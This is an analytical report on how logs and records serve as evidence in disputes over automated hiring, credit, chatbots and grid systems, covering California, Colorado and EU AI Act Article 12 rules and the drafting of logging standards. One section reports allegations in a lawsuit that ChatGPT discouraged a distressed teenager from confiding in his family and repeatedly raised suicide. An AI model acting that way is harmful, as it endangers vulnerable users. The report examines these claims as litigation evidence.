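Timestamps can help show that a decision was automated. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit against a maker of hiring software, the plaintiff said he had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in 2024 and treated rejections at such hours as a sign of automation.

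Dana's own file could not show that the tool favoured men. Suppose 200 women and 200 men applied, and 30 women and 60 men scored at least 70. The pass rates are 15 and 30 percent, so women passed half as often as men. A ratio below four-fifths is a sign of adverse impact under a rule of thumb from federal guidelines of 1978. Calculating the ratio requires every applicant's score and sex, and some applicants will have declined to state their sex.

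Even that result would not prove that Dana lost her interview because she is a woman. An expert with the version of the tool that scored her could rerun her résumé, changing one detail at a time. If she scores 74 with the correct employment date and still scores 61 under a man's name, she probably lost the interview because of the date error, not her name. This small-scale replay needs the old model. California's rule plainly covers the tool's input and output data, but it is less clear that an employer must keep a working copy of the tool.

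The four-year rule also doesn't let Dana read any of this. She would have to obtain it through a complaint to the state or a lawsuit. Separate regulations under California's privacy law, which take effect on January 1, 2027, will give some people direct access. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes a right to learn how a system processed one's information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. But the regulations cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. Dana would have no such right if a recruiter who understood the scores had reviewed her file along with other relevant information and had the authority to decide otherwise.

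### Credit: a reason with every refusal

Since the 1970s, loan applicants in the US have had a right to the reasons for a refusal. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It may not simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

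If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act says the notice must also include the name of the agency that supplied the report, the credit score used, and the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. In the invented log entry earlier, the lender found three items in the applicant's credit file. The applicant could use the notice to find out what those items were.

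A stated reason is a calculation made from the model, though, and the method matters. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons behind a credit score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. The following invented figures show how the two can disagree:

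| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 33 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 14 | 15 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 18 points for credit history when measured against those who just passed, and 18 points for card balances when measured against all applicants. Both answers are legitimate, so an outsider checking a notice also needs the points, the averages and the method. The choice of method can matter even more with a machine-learning model that has hundreds of interacting inputs.

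Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant, along with the information they used to evaluate the application, the notice and the statement of reasons. A lender that decides entirely by computer may keep only the information it entered into the system, rather than the full written application. Those records would not reveal an error like the one in Dana's case, where the data did not match the document.

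The retention period is also shorter than the five years a borrower has to sue under the Act. A lender that refused someone in January 2026 could delete the file in March 2028, almost three years before that person's deadline to sue. The lender must keep the file longer if it learns of an investigation or lawsuit, but that helps only people who act within the first 25 months.

Comparing groups is also difficult because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex, except for mortgages and a few other cases. The rule is meant to stop lenders from using the answers to discriminate, but analysts then have to estimate these characteristics from names and addresses, which makes other kinds of discrimination harder to prove.

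### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions in fields including jobs, loans, housing, insurance and education. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

Developers and deployers must keep, for at least three years, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The period starts when the record is created for developers and when the decision is made for deployers. Developers' records include version identifiers and changelogs, while deployers' records "may include" them, "as applicable". The statute does not expressly require anyone to log each input and output.

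The disclosure duties probably lead to more record-keeping. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a deployer must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to get more details, including the version number and the sources of personal data. The person can also ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the attorney general's office issued in August, went into much more detail. If a score was a principal reason for the outcome, the notice would have to state the score and the data behind it. On request, the company would have to hand over every input about the person. If Dana had applied in Denver under these rules, she could have learned that she scored 61, found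 the wrong date and had the employer redo the decision with the correct date. She could not have demanded that the score itself be corrected.

For every human review, the August draft would require a file that shows:

- who the reviewer was, and their authority and training
- when the review took place
- what evidence the reviewer had, and what they could see of the tool's limits, inputs and main factors
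- whether they approved, changed or overrode the output, with a written justification

Such a file would help distinguish a real review from a click on "approve". A company that could not explain the principal reasons for an output would also be in breach. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that employers could not use a tool for Colorado decisions if its vendor could not supply those reasons.

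The office revised the draft on October 6, but business groups still objected. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates and then commit fraud. He also objects to naming every data source, including a company's suppliers' suppliers, and wants companies to disclose categories instead. A single score reveals little about a model, so the fraud argument seems stronger for fraud-detection tools than for résumé screening. Categories would also do little to help someone whose file contains an error, because a label like "public records" doesn't identify which court or database to contact. Crenshaw's complaint about timing is more persuasive, because a company that doesn't hold the relevant data itself would have 15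 days to list every third party that does.

The rules also affect which tools the law covers. The August notice offered two tests for "materially influence", and Crenshaw welcomes the office's choice of the second. According to Byte Back (2026), that test concerns whether a qualified person analysed other information and gave the tool's output a significantly smaller role. An employer that wants to keep its tool outside the law's scope therefore has a reason to document its recruiters' independent work.

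Critics think the replacement removed too much. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirement for risk-management programmes among the losses. The replacement also dropped the 2024 law's impact assessments, which would have given investigators an analysis of how a tool might affect different groups, written before any dispute arose. The new law's records mostly concern individual decisions and product versions.

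Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. Dana could not sue over a missing notice, but she could still sue for discrimination under existing law. Enforcement may also start late. In April 2026 a court paused enforcement of the 2024 law in a suit by xAI. According to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), xAI will request an injunction only after the attorney general has finished rules for the 2024 law or its successor, and the pause will last until 14 days after the ruling on that request.

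### When the conversation is the evidence

In a dispute over a chatbot, the conversation contains both the input and the output. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI in a California court. His father had found months of ChatGPT conversations on Adam's phone, and the family printed more than 3,000 pages of them.

The complaint quotes these conversations at length. It alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Raine from letting his family see how distressed he was, and that it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company never stopped the conversations.

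OpenAI relied on the same conversations in its defence. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death, accused the family of quoting selectively, and filed fuller transcripts with the court under seal. It said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

The two counts are compatible, and a court can check both against a complete log, but not against excerpts chosen by either side. Even a complete log cannot show whether the conversations caused the death or why the model responded as it did. The family also alleges that OpenAI had relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm. To prove that, they need the company's instructions to the model, test results and staff messages. They also need OpenAI's records to show what its moderation system flagged, because a user's copy of a conversation doesn't include that.

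The Raines could open their son's account, but the estate of Suzanne Adams had fewer of the chat records. Her son killed her and then himself in August 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT, some of which he had posted online. The estate sued OpenAI in December, alleging that the company had refused to provide the full history.

Colorado's new Chatbot Safety Act requires operators to have protocols for suicide and self-harm and to report each year on how well their safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The annual reports could reveal a general failure, but the Act may not help such a family, which would still need a record of the conversation.

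### Millions of other people's chats

Courts can also make a company keep conversations for a dispute that doesn't involve the people who wrote them. The May 2025 order in *The New York Times*'s copyright suit covered ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid accounts, as well as businesses that used OpenAI's models without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI had to keep the covered chats even if a user had deleted them or a privacy law would have required deletion.

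The news publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the conversation. If so, ordinary deletion would permanently remove the most relevant evidence first. OpenAI replied that this was speculation, that it had not destroyed data to hide evidence, and that the preservation order forced it to break its promises to users. The magistrate judge also refused to let a user intervene. The user had called the order a mass surveillance programme, and the judge answered that it only required a private company to retain data for a lawsuit. When the general duty to preserve data ended that September, OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts that the publishers had flagged.

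The later argument was about which chats OpenAI had to hand over. The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later tried to supply only the conversations involving the plaintiffs, arguing that more than 99.99 percent of the sample was irrelevant and that whole conversations reveal far more about a person than single questions do.

The publishers wanted the rest partly to work out how common copying is. If a search finds 200 conversations that reproduce news articles, the rate can be calculated only if the total is known. With a total of 20 million, it is one in 100,000. Conversations without copied articles could also show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defence. The magistrate judge agreed that these conversations were relevant. On appeal, OpenAI cited a case about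 secretly recorded phone calls, but the district judge found that case different because ChatGPT's users had submitted their conversations voluntarily.

The publishers were right about the denominator, and Dana's lawyer would need other applicants' scores for the same reason. But a résumé score reveals much less about a person than a conversation about an illness or a marriage does. Few people in the sample can have expected that a newspaper's lawyers might read what they typed.

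### Privacy and the need to keep evidence

Data-protection laws push companies to hold less personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tells them to collect only what they need, to keep it no longer than necessary and, in many cases, to erase it on request. A log kept in case somebody sues fits poorly with these principles. Most of the people in it will never have a dispute, but all of them are exposed if someone steals it or a court orders its disclosure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should preserve the context of incidents, and acknowledges that logging user data for this purpose raises privacy concerns.

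Under the GDPR, a company may refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. A person can also require a company to keep data it no longer needs, if the person needs it for their own legal claim.

Keeping records briefly by default, and longer once the company learns of a complaint, follows the same idea and resembles what Ezell and colleagues recommend for agent logs. California's employment law and Regulation B both extend retention in this way, although their basic periods are far longer. This works only if somebody notices the harm before the records are deleted. Companies should not leave that to their own detectors, because Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A user or a bereaved relative should therefore be able to stop the deletion with a simple request, without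 filing a lawsuit.

Pseudonyms, which replace names with codes, protect people better in records of scores than in records of conversations. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Chatbot users often reveal more, including their workplaces, diagnoses and relatives' names. Sidhu and colleagues warn that pseudonyms and aggregation may not prevent people from being identified.

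Restricting access reduces a different risk, casual misuse. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the chats it was preserving. However, a later court order can give more people access.

The case for long retention is much stronger for decisions than for conversations. An application, a score, a version number and a statement of reasons take up little space, and the employer or lender already has most of them. Keeping them until the deadline for a claim has passed adds a modest privacy risk. Keeping every chat that long would store a huge amount of private information for the sake of a few lawsuits.

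Chatbot users could hold the evidence themselves. A company could let them download each conversation with the model version attached, keep only a hash of that file, and delete its own copy of the text on schedule. The hash could authenticate the user's copy in a later dispute. This would not help a user who never saved a copy, or a family that could not open the user's account.

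## The EU AI Act's Article 12

In the EU, a screening tool like the one that rejected Dana is a high-risk AI system. From December 2027, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of any new tool like this to make it capable of logging what it does. The employer will have to tell applicants that it uses the tool. Neither duty entitles an applicant to a copy of the log, and Article 12 lets the provider decide most of what the log contains.

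### Recording over a system's lifetime

The article's first paragraph requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events "over the lifetime of the system", so notes that staff write up afterwards are not enough. "Lifetime" refers to how long the system must be able to log, not how long anyone must keep an entry. A system in its fifteenth year of service must still be able to log, but its owner may have deleted every entry more than six months old.

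Article 12 does not require anyone to switch logging on. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, partly does so by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. A deployer that switches logging off against those instructions breaks the law. If the instructions don't mention logging, the case against the deployer is weaker, although a duty to keep logs makes little sense unless the system generates some.

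### Three purposes

The second paragraph requires enough logging to make the system traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". The provider defines that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so its own description of the product affects how much it must log. The system must be able to record events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which it may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
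- post-market monitoring, the provider's continuing check on how the product performs after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

A substantial modification is a change made after sale that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. This definition is probably the best textual argument for logging version numbers. If a supplier replaced the language model inside a screening tool and women's scores fell the next day, an investigator would need to know when the switch happened.

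The Act takes its definition of "risk" from an older EU regulation on product safety. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if it could harm people's health and safety, consumers, the environment, public security or other public interests (Eurlexa, 2024). In the Commission's text, *Article 79* narrows this for AI to risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A blackout that endangers hospital patients counts, as does a hiring tool that discriminates, but damage to a river counts only if it also threatens people.

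Article 12 covers situations that "may result" in such a risk, so a system must be able to record near misses as well as accidents. Records of earlier near misses should help people investigating a catastrophe determine whether anyone had reason to expect it.

When a national market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules, has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk, it must check whether the system complies with the whole Act. If the system does not comply, the authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Logs can provide both the reason for the check and evidence for it.

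All three purposes concern work done by providers, deployers and authorities. None of them is to help an applicant prove discrimination, but she may benefit indirectly, because an authority investigating discrimination would want many of the same records.

### A face-recognition search

The third paragraph lists specific fields, and it is the only part of Article 12 that does. It applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. Suppose a detective uses a new system in February 2028 to identify a thief filmed by a shop's camera. The four required items might look like this:

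```
period of use:   2028-02-09, 10:14:06 to 10:21:40
database:        custody photographs, copy of 2028-02-08
matched input:   shop camera still 0417
verified by:     officer 2281, officer 3107
```

The entry lists two officers because Article 14 of the Act generally forbids a deployer from acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police where confirmation by two people would be disproportionate.

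If the police arrest the wrong man, his lawyer can use these four items to find out which officers confirmed the match and ask what they saw, and an expert can judge whether the still was too blurred. But the list leaves out the similarity score, the other candidates, the software version and even the custody photograph that the system matched with the still. It also leaves out the input for any search without a match, so no one could work out from these items alone how often the system misses someone.

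The four items are a minimum, and the general test in the second paragraph still applies. Under that test, a provider would probably also have to log the similarity score, because it would be hard to argue that the score is irrelevant to the risk of a false match.

Article 26 separately requires police to document each search of stored images in the relevant police file and to show that record, excluding sensitive operational data, to the market surveillance and data-protection authorities on request. Police usually also need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, which they must request within 48 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Deleting the data protects the privacy of the person the system identified, but it may also destroy the image that person needs to show why the system picked them.

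### A failure on the electricity grid

The Act also classes AI safety components used in supplying electricity as high-risk. A failure in one could affect millions of people, but the Act doesn't list any fields that their logs must contain.

Whether a system is a safety component depends partly on the AI Act's definition, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, with no bearing on safety, does not qualify. A provider might market software that forecasts electricity demand as an efficiency tool and conclude that Article 12 does not apply. That conclusion would be wrong if a bad forecast could cause a dangerous blackout, but someone would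 have to notice the mistake before it could be corrected.

Suppose a grid company uses an AI system that is clearly a safety component. It reads 2,000 sensors ten times a second and disconnects a district when it predicts that a power line will overload. One evening, a faulty sensor repeats the same value for four minutes, causing the system to miscalculate the load and wrongly disconnect three districts. The sudden fall in demand raises the voltage, which trips generators and then equipment in a neighbouring company's network.

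A provider could log only commands and alarms because it considers these the events relevant to risk. Investigators would then see three orders to disconnect but not the frozen sensor value that led to them. Another provider could record every reading, every prediction, the model version and each action by the control-room staff, and both providers could claim in good faith to have followed Article 12.

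Storage costs would not justify the thinner log. The sensors produce 20,000 readings a second, or about 1.7 billion a day. At 16 bytes each, that is about 28 gigabytes a day and five terabytes over six months, which fits on a single large disk. The grid company probably stores sensor data elsewhere too, but only the AI system's log can show which values reached it.

Investigators would also have to combine this log with the neighbouring company's logs to find out which equipment failed first. Article 12 doesn't set a standard for clocks, and it expressly requires timestamps only in its list for biometric systems. If the two companies' clocks differ by three seconds and the failures occurred within two seconds of each other, the combined logs could show them in the wrong order.

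The provider is also likely to be the only one to check its choice of events before sale. Of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the Act currently provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems, so the provider of a grid system assesses its own system.

### Keeping the logs and reading them

Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, the same minimum that applies to providers, and both duties cover only logs under the party's own control. An employer that rents a screening tool may therefore hold almost no logs, while the provider holds the scores. Data-protection law can shorten the period. Under Article 26, deployers that are banks or other financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same rule for providers.

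A six-month retention period for logs is better suited to investigating a blackout than a rejected job application. People notice a blackout within minutes, so authorities have time to request the logs, although records of the earliest signs may be gone if the fault developed slowly. A rejected applicant may need a year to suspect discrimination, and by then the logs may have been deleted. California's four-year rule gives applicants far more time.

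Authorities can ask providers for their logs, and deployers must cooperate too. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments give it stronger powers, allowing it to enter a company's premises, copy records and order the company to keep any data needed to assess compliance.

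A retention order of this kind could prevent logs from being deleted after six months. But the AI Office's authority over model developers' own systems excludes safety components for critical infrastructure, so a grid system would normally stay with national authorities. The amendments don't give those authorities the same express power to order retention. This seems backwards, because lost evidence could matter most for the grid.

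Bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can also get information, but they must now ask the market surveillance authority, which requests it from the company where necessary. The Act gives affected people a right to complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation from the deployer. An explanation may be easier to read than a log, but the deployer writes it, and Article 12 gives the affected person no right to compare it with the log.

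### Why the dates moved

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022, the Parliament settled its own in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement in December 2023. The final text appeared in July 2024. The 2026 amendments postponed the logging duties but left the wording of Articles 12, 19, 26 and 79 unchanged.

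Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, face recognition and critical infrastructure, and a year later for AI in products already under EU safety law. Companies could not know exactly what would satisfy Article 12 because the technical standards were not ready. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Several countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The amending law cites these two delays and the likely rise in compliance costs.

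The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved both deadlines, to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Ireland was among those that had preferred fixed dates. It called them essential for legal certainty in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper of member states' comments.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments as mostly cosmetic and argues that they only gave the EU more time. This is largely right about logging. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, including the one on logging. The logging duty will take effect even if that standard is late again.

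Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. An authority can therefore investigate a dangerous AI system that the Act does not yet require to have a log.

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the new date can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A grid controller first sold in November 2027 could enter service in 2032 without the logging capability that Article 12 requires. But systems intended for public authorities, including police face recognition, must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they were first sold before the new date.

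The amendments also allow the Commission to limit the logging duties for some AI in regulated products, where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify these cases. Machinery now falls under its own regulation, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

### What happens between the tool and the recruiter

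Critics of Article 12 also doubt that a compliant log would contain the information people need after something goes wrong. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that current logs mainly record the software's inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors, while many serious failures arise from how people and the software interact, for example when nobody is sure who has the final say.

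The paper proposes a minimum set of extra log entries. They would record when authority passes between a person and the system, whether the system kept to its declared role, when a human checked it, how people corrected misunderstandings, what information supported an answer, and who owned the final decision.

In a case like Dana's, an ordinary log might contain a score of 61 and a rejection. The extra entries could show that the recruiter recorded as making the decision opened the candidate's file for four seconds and left the recommendation unchanged. That would be strong evidence that the human review was a formality.

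The paper's other example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. This case is less persuasive as a criticism of Article 12, because an airline's chatbot would not normally be high-risk under the Act and the customer already had a screenshot of the conversation. A better log would not have settled the dispute, which was mainly about whether the airline was responsible for the chatbot's answer.

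Article 12 gives the paper some support. Logging must help deployers monitor the system in use, and a deployer ought to notice if a recruiter approves every recommendation within seconds. The article also requires logs from biometric systems to identify the people who verify a match. But legislators included that requirement only for biometric systems, which makes it harder to argue that the general rule always implies it. Automatic logging also can't capture discussions that happen outside the system, such as a conversation between two recruiters.

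Deployers therefore need their own records. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that many companies assume their vendor's documents will meet this need. A vendor can show how it designed and tested the tool, but not how a particular recruiter used it.

### From a complete log to a legal finding

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, makes the more general objection that a complete and unaltered log can still be insufficient for answering a legal question. For yes-or-no questions about specific events, Janssen argues that the record must connect the events to the relevant legal category, such as "protected data", and show the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as whether one piece of information came from another.

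He gives four examples, starting from a bare log that records only what action took place, when, and whether the system permitted it:

| Question | What the bare log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company's controlled environment? | An agent sent something | Whether the content was protected and the destination was outside |
| Could a human have intervened? | The action went ahead | Who had authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
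| Did confidential information cross an internal barrier? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
| Was an agent's delegated authority valid? | The agent used it | Whether the permission covered the action and was still in force |

In the case of the internal barrier, suppose agent A reads a confidential file about a merger at 09:02 and agent B messages the bank's trading desk at 09:05. Both actions are permitted. B's message could rely on the file or on a newspaper article, but the bare log would be identical, so no method of analysing it could be right in both cases. Making the log tamper-evident would not help, because it never included the source of B's information.

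This argument is sound partly because Janssen defines the log so narrowly. If the log also contained the text of the file and the message, a lawyer could decide afterwards whether the content was confidential, without a legal label in the log. The relation between events is harder to recover later. METR, for example, needed the contents of both the message board and the transcripts to trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

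Janssen has designed an experiment to test this but has not reported results. Three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, the first using a bare log, the second a log with links showing where information came from, and the third a log with both links and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third, he would accept that his criterion is false or trivial for such cases. The criterion also excludes questions about patterns, such as whether a tool discriminates, which are central to many disputes over hiring and credit.

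He relies more on Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and intervene, and does not claim that Article 12 requires his kind of record. He argues that a company can't prove effective oversight from a log that doesn't show who could have stopped which actions. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, and it corrects a common simplification. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, for example, suggests that a verifiable chain of receipts, signed with a key the agent cannot reach, would satisfy what Article 12 is "getting at". Such a chain would protect whatever the provider chose to record, but complying with Article 12 also depends on whether the provider recorded the relevant events.

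### One decision, several logs

Links between events become even more important when several agents share a decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, identifies three problems: no single step contains the decision, the evidence ends up in separate logs, and it becomes unclear who is responsible. He compares four kinds of system on six properties that he thinks a decision record should have, including the decision's context, its logic and any human override. Systems that apply fixed, human-written rules supply five of the six by design, while multi-agent systems fully supply none. These scores come from his own analysis and scoring scheme, not from tests of working systems.

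Suppose a lender's agent asks another company's agent to confirm an applicant's income. The second agent misreads a payslip and returns €1,900 instead of €2,900, and a third agent then refuses the loan. The lender's log contains the wrong figure, marked as confirmed. The payslip and the misreading are in the other company's log, perhaps under a different reference number.

Article 12 applies to a "high-risk AI system", so the logging duty depends on what counts as part of that system. If one provider sells all three agents as a single product, it must make the whole product traceable. If it buys the income check from a supplier, Article 25 requires a written agreement between them on the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. The provider could use this requirement to demand matching reference numbers and a common retention period. The Act also requires post-market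 monitoring to consider interactions with other AI systems where relevant, which is a reason to log the exchange between agents.

The text is therefore better suited to such systems than the criticism suggests, but it relies on the provider's bargaining power, and a small software company can't easily make a large model developer change its logs. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions that a provider can ask about its own hiring system. They found that a provider building on another company's model may be unable to get the technical information it needs, although the law holds that provider responsible for the finished system.

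### The case for a flexible rule

Supporters of a purpose-based rule can point out that Article 12 doesn't need new wording to meet most of these criticisms, because it covers events relevant to risk, including some that a fixed list written in 2024 might have left out. For example, if failures tend to occur when recruiters approve scores without reading them, those approvals are relevant. If agents from different companies begin to share decisions, their messages become relevant too.

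The EU used similar reasoning in 2026 when it dropped a planned compulsory template for post-market monitoring plans, so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisations. It still asked the Commission to publish a voluntary template.

Lists also have gaps, such as the missing similarity score, and companies may treat a minimum as all they have to do.

Under the flexible rule, the provider first decides which events to log, usually with no outside check. An authority can later find that the provider chose the wrong events and fine it or order changes, but it can't recover what the system never recorded. This matters more for rare disasters than for routine decisions. A hiring tool makes thousands of decisions a year, so complaints can expose a poor log in time to improve it, but a grid controller may have only one serious failure, and its provider has to choose the right events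 before it happens.

A short list of required fields for all high-risk systems would reduce this risk, and providers could still choose the other fields according to the system's purpose. Almost any investigator would want an accurate time, the model version and an identifier that links the entries for one decision. Article 12 already combines a general rule with a minimum list, but only for biometric identification.

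## The two draft logging standards behind Article 12

Article 12 states what a provider's logs are for but mostly doesn't specify which events they must record. Two draft standards should supply more of the detail. prEN 18229-1 is a European standard for the AI Act, and ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI logging in general.

### From a request to a legal presumption

The European Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The request lists the legal requirements that need standards. The Commission made its first request on AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in 2025. The *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for standards, including "record keeping through logging capabilities".

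A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials attend as observers. It said they explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but do not write the text or vote.

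When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. Anyone can respond through a national body. The members of CEN and CENELEC then normally hold a formal vote, and the two organisations ratify the result.

A ratified standard gains special legal force only when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Before doing so, the Commission checks whether the standard meets the request and offers the protection the law requires. In February 2025 about a dozen officials tried out this review on all the AI drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. A member state or the European Parliament can still object after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

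The reference creates the presumption of conformity, which puts the burden on an authority to prove that a company following the standard has broken the law. An annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

The grid controller disconnected three districts because of a frozen sensor. If the controller's provider had followed a cited logging standard, an authority that found the log too sparse would have to prove that the provider had misapplied the standard or that the log still didn't meet the Act's requirements. A provider could comply without using the standard, but it would then have to show that its log met those requirements.

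If standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any "at this stage", although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. The Commission prefers standards because they reflect current technology and an agreement among the people who will use them, but this leaves no official substitute ready if the logging standard is late again.

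### Who sits on the committee

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which has a seat on JTC 21, reports in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) that about 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. There is no public list of the members' employers.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) tried to fill that gap. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members. Companies and consultancies accounted for 55 percent of them (about 79 people), according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). In written questions that the European Commission (2025) answered, the group put academia at 16 percent (about 23) and civil society at 9 percent (about 13).

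The Commission cites a survey with a different result from the campaigners' tally. JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, and civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. Both figures could be right, because a self-employed consultant might count as independent in the survey and as a consultant in the tally. Outsiders can't easily check, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission has no official statistics.

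Neither count shows who wrote the logging clauses. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a large company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years, while ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work.

Corporate Europe Observatory objects that the EU is using standards to implement requirements on fundamental rights for the first time, and that large technology companies are in effect writing their own rules. Karen Yeung, a professor quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, thinks standards that affect people's rights should come from open public deliberation. The concern applies to logging because a provider benefits from a rule that lets it choose which events to record. A log with fewer events is cheaper to keep and gives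 a claimant less to use.

The Commission responds that turning a law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. The campaigners want JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answers that this would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. It also points out that a small-business association leads the working group on risk management, that ETUC leads the one on inclusiveness, and that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

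That is a good argument for letting companies take part, but it doesn't explain why the public can't know which companies do. The committee's code of conduct protects participants from having informal remarks attributed to them or their employers. Publishing a list of members and their employers wouldn't change that.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on November 25, 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) finds no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepts that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work, but encourages the Commission to press them for more transparency.

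### Paying to read the rules

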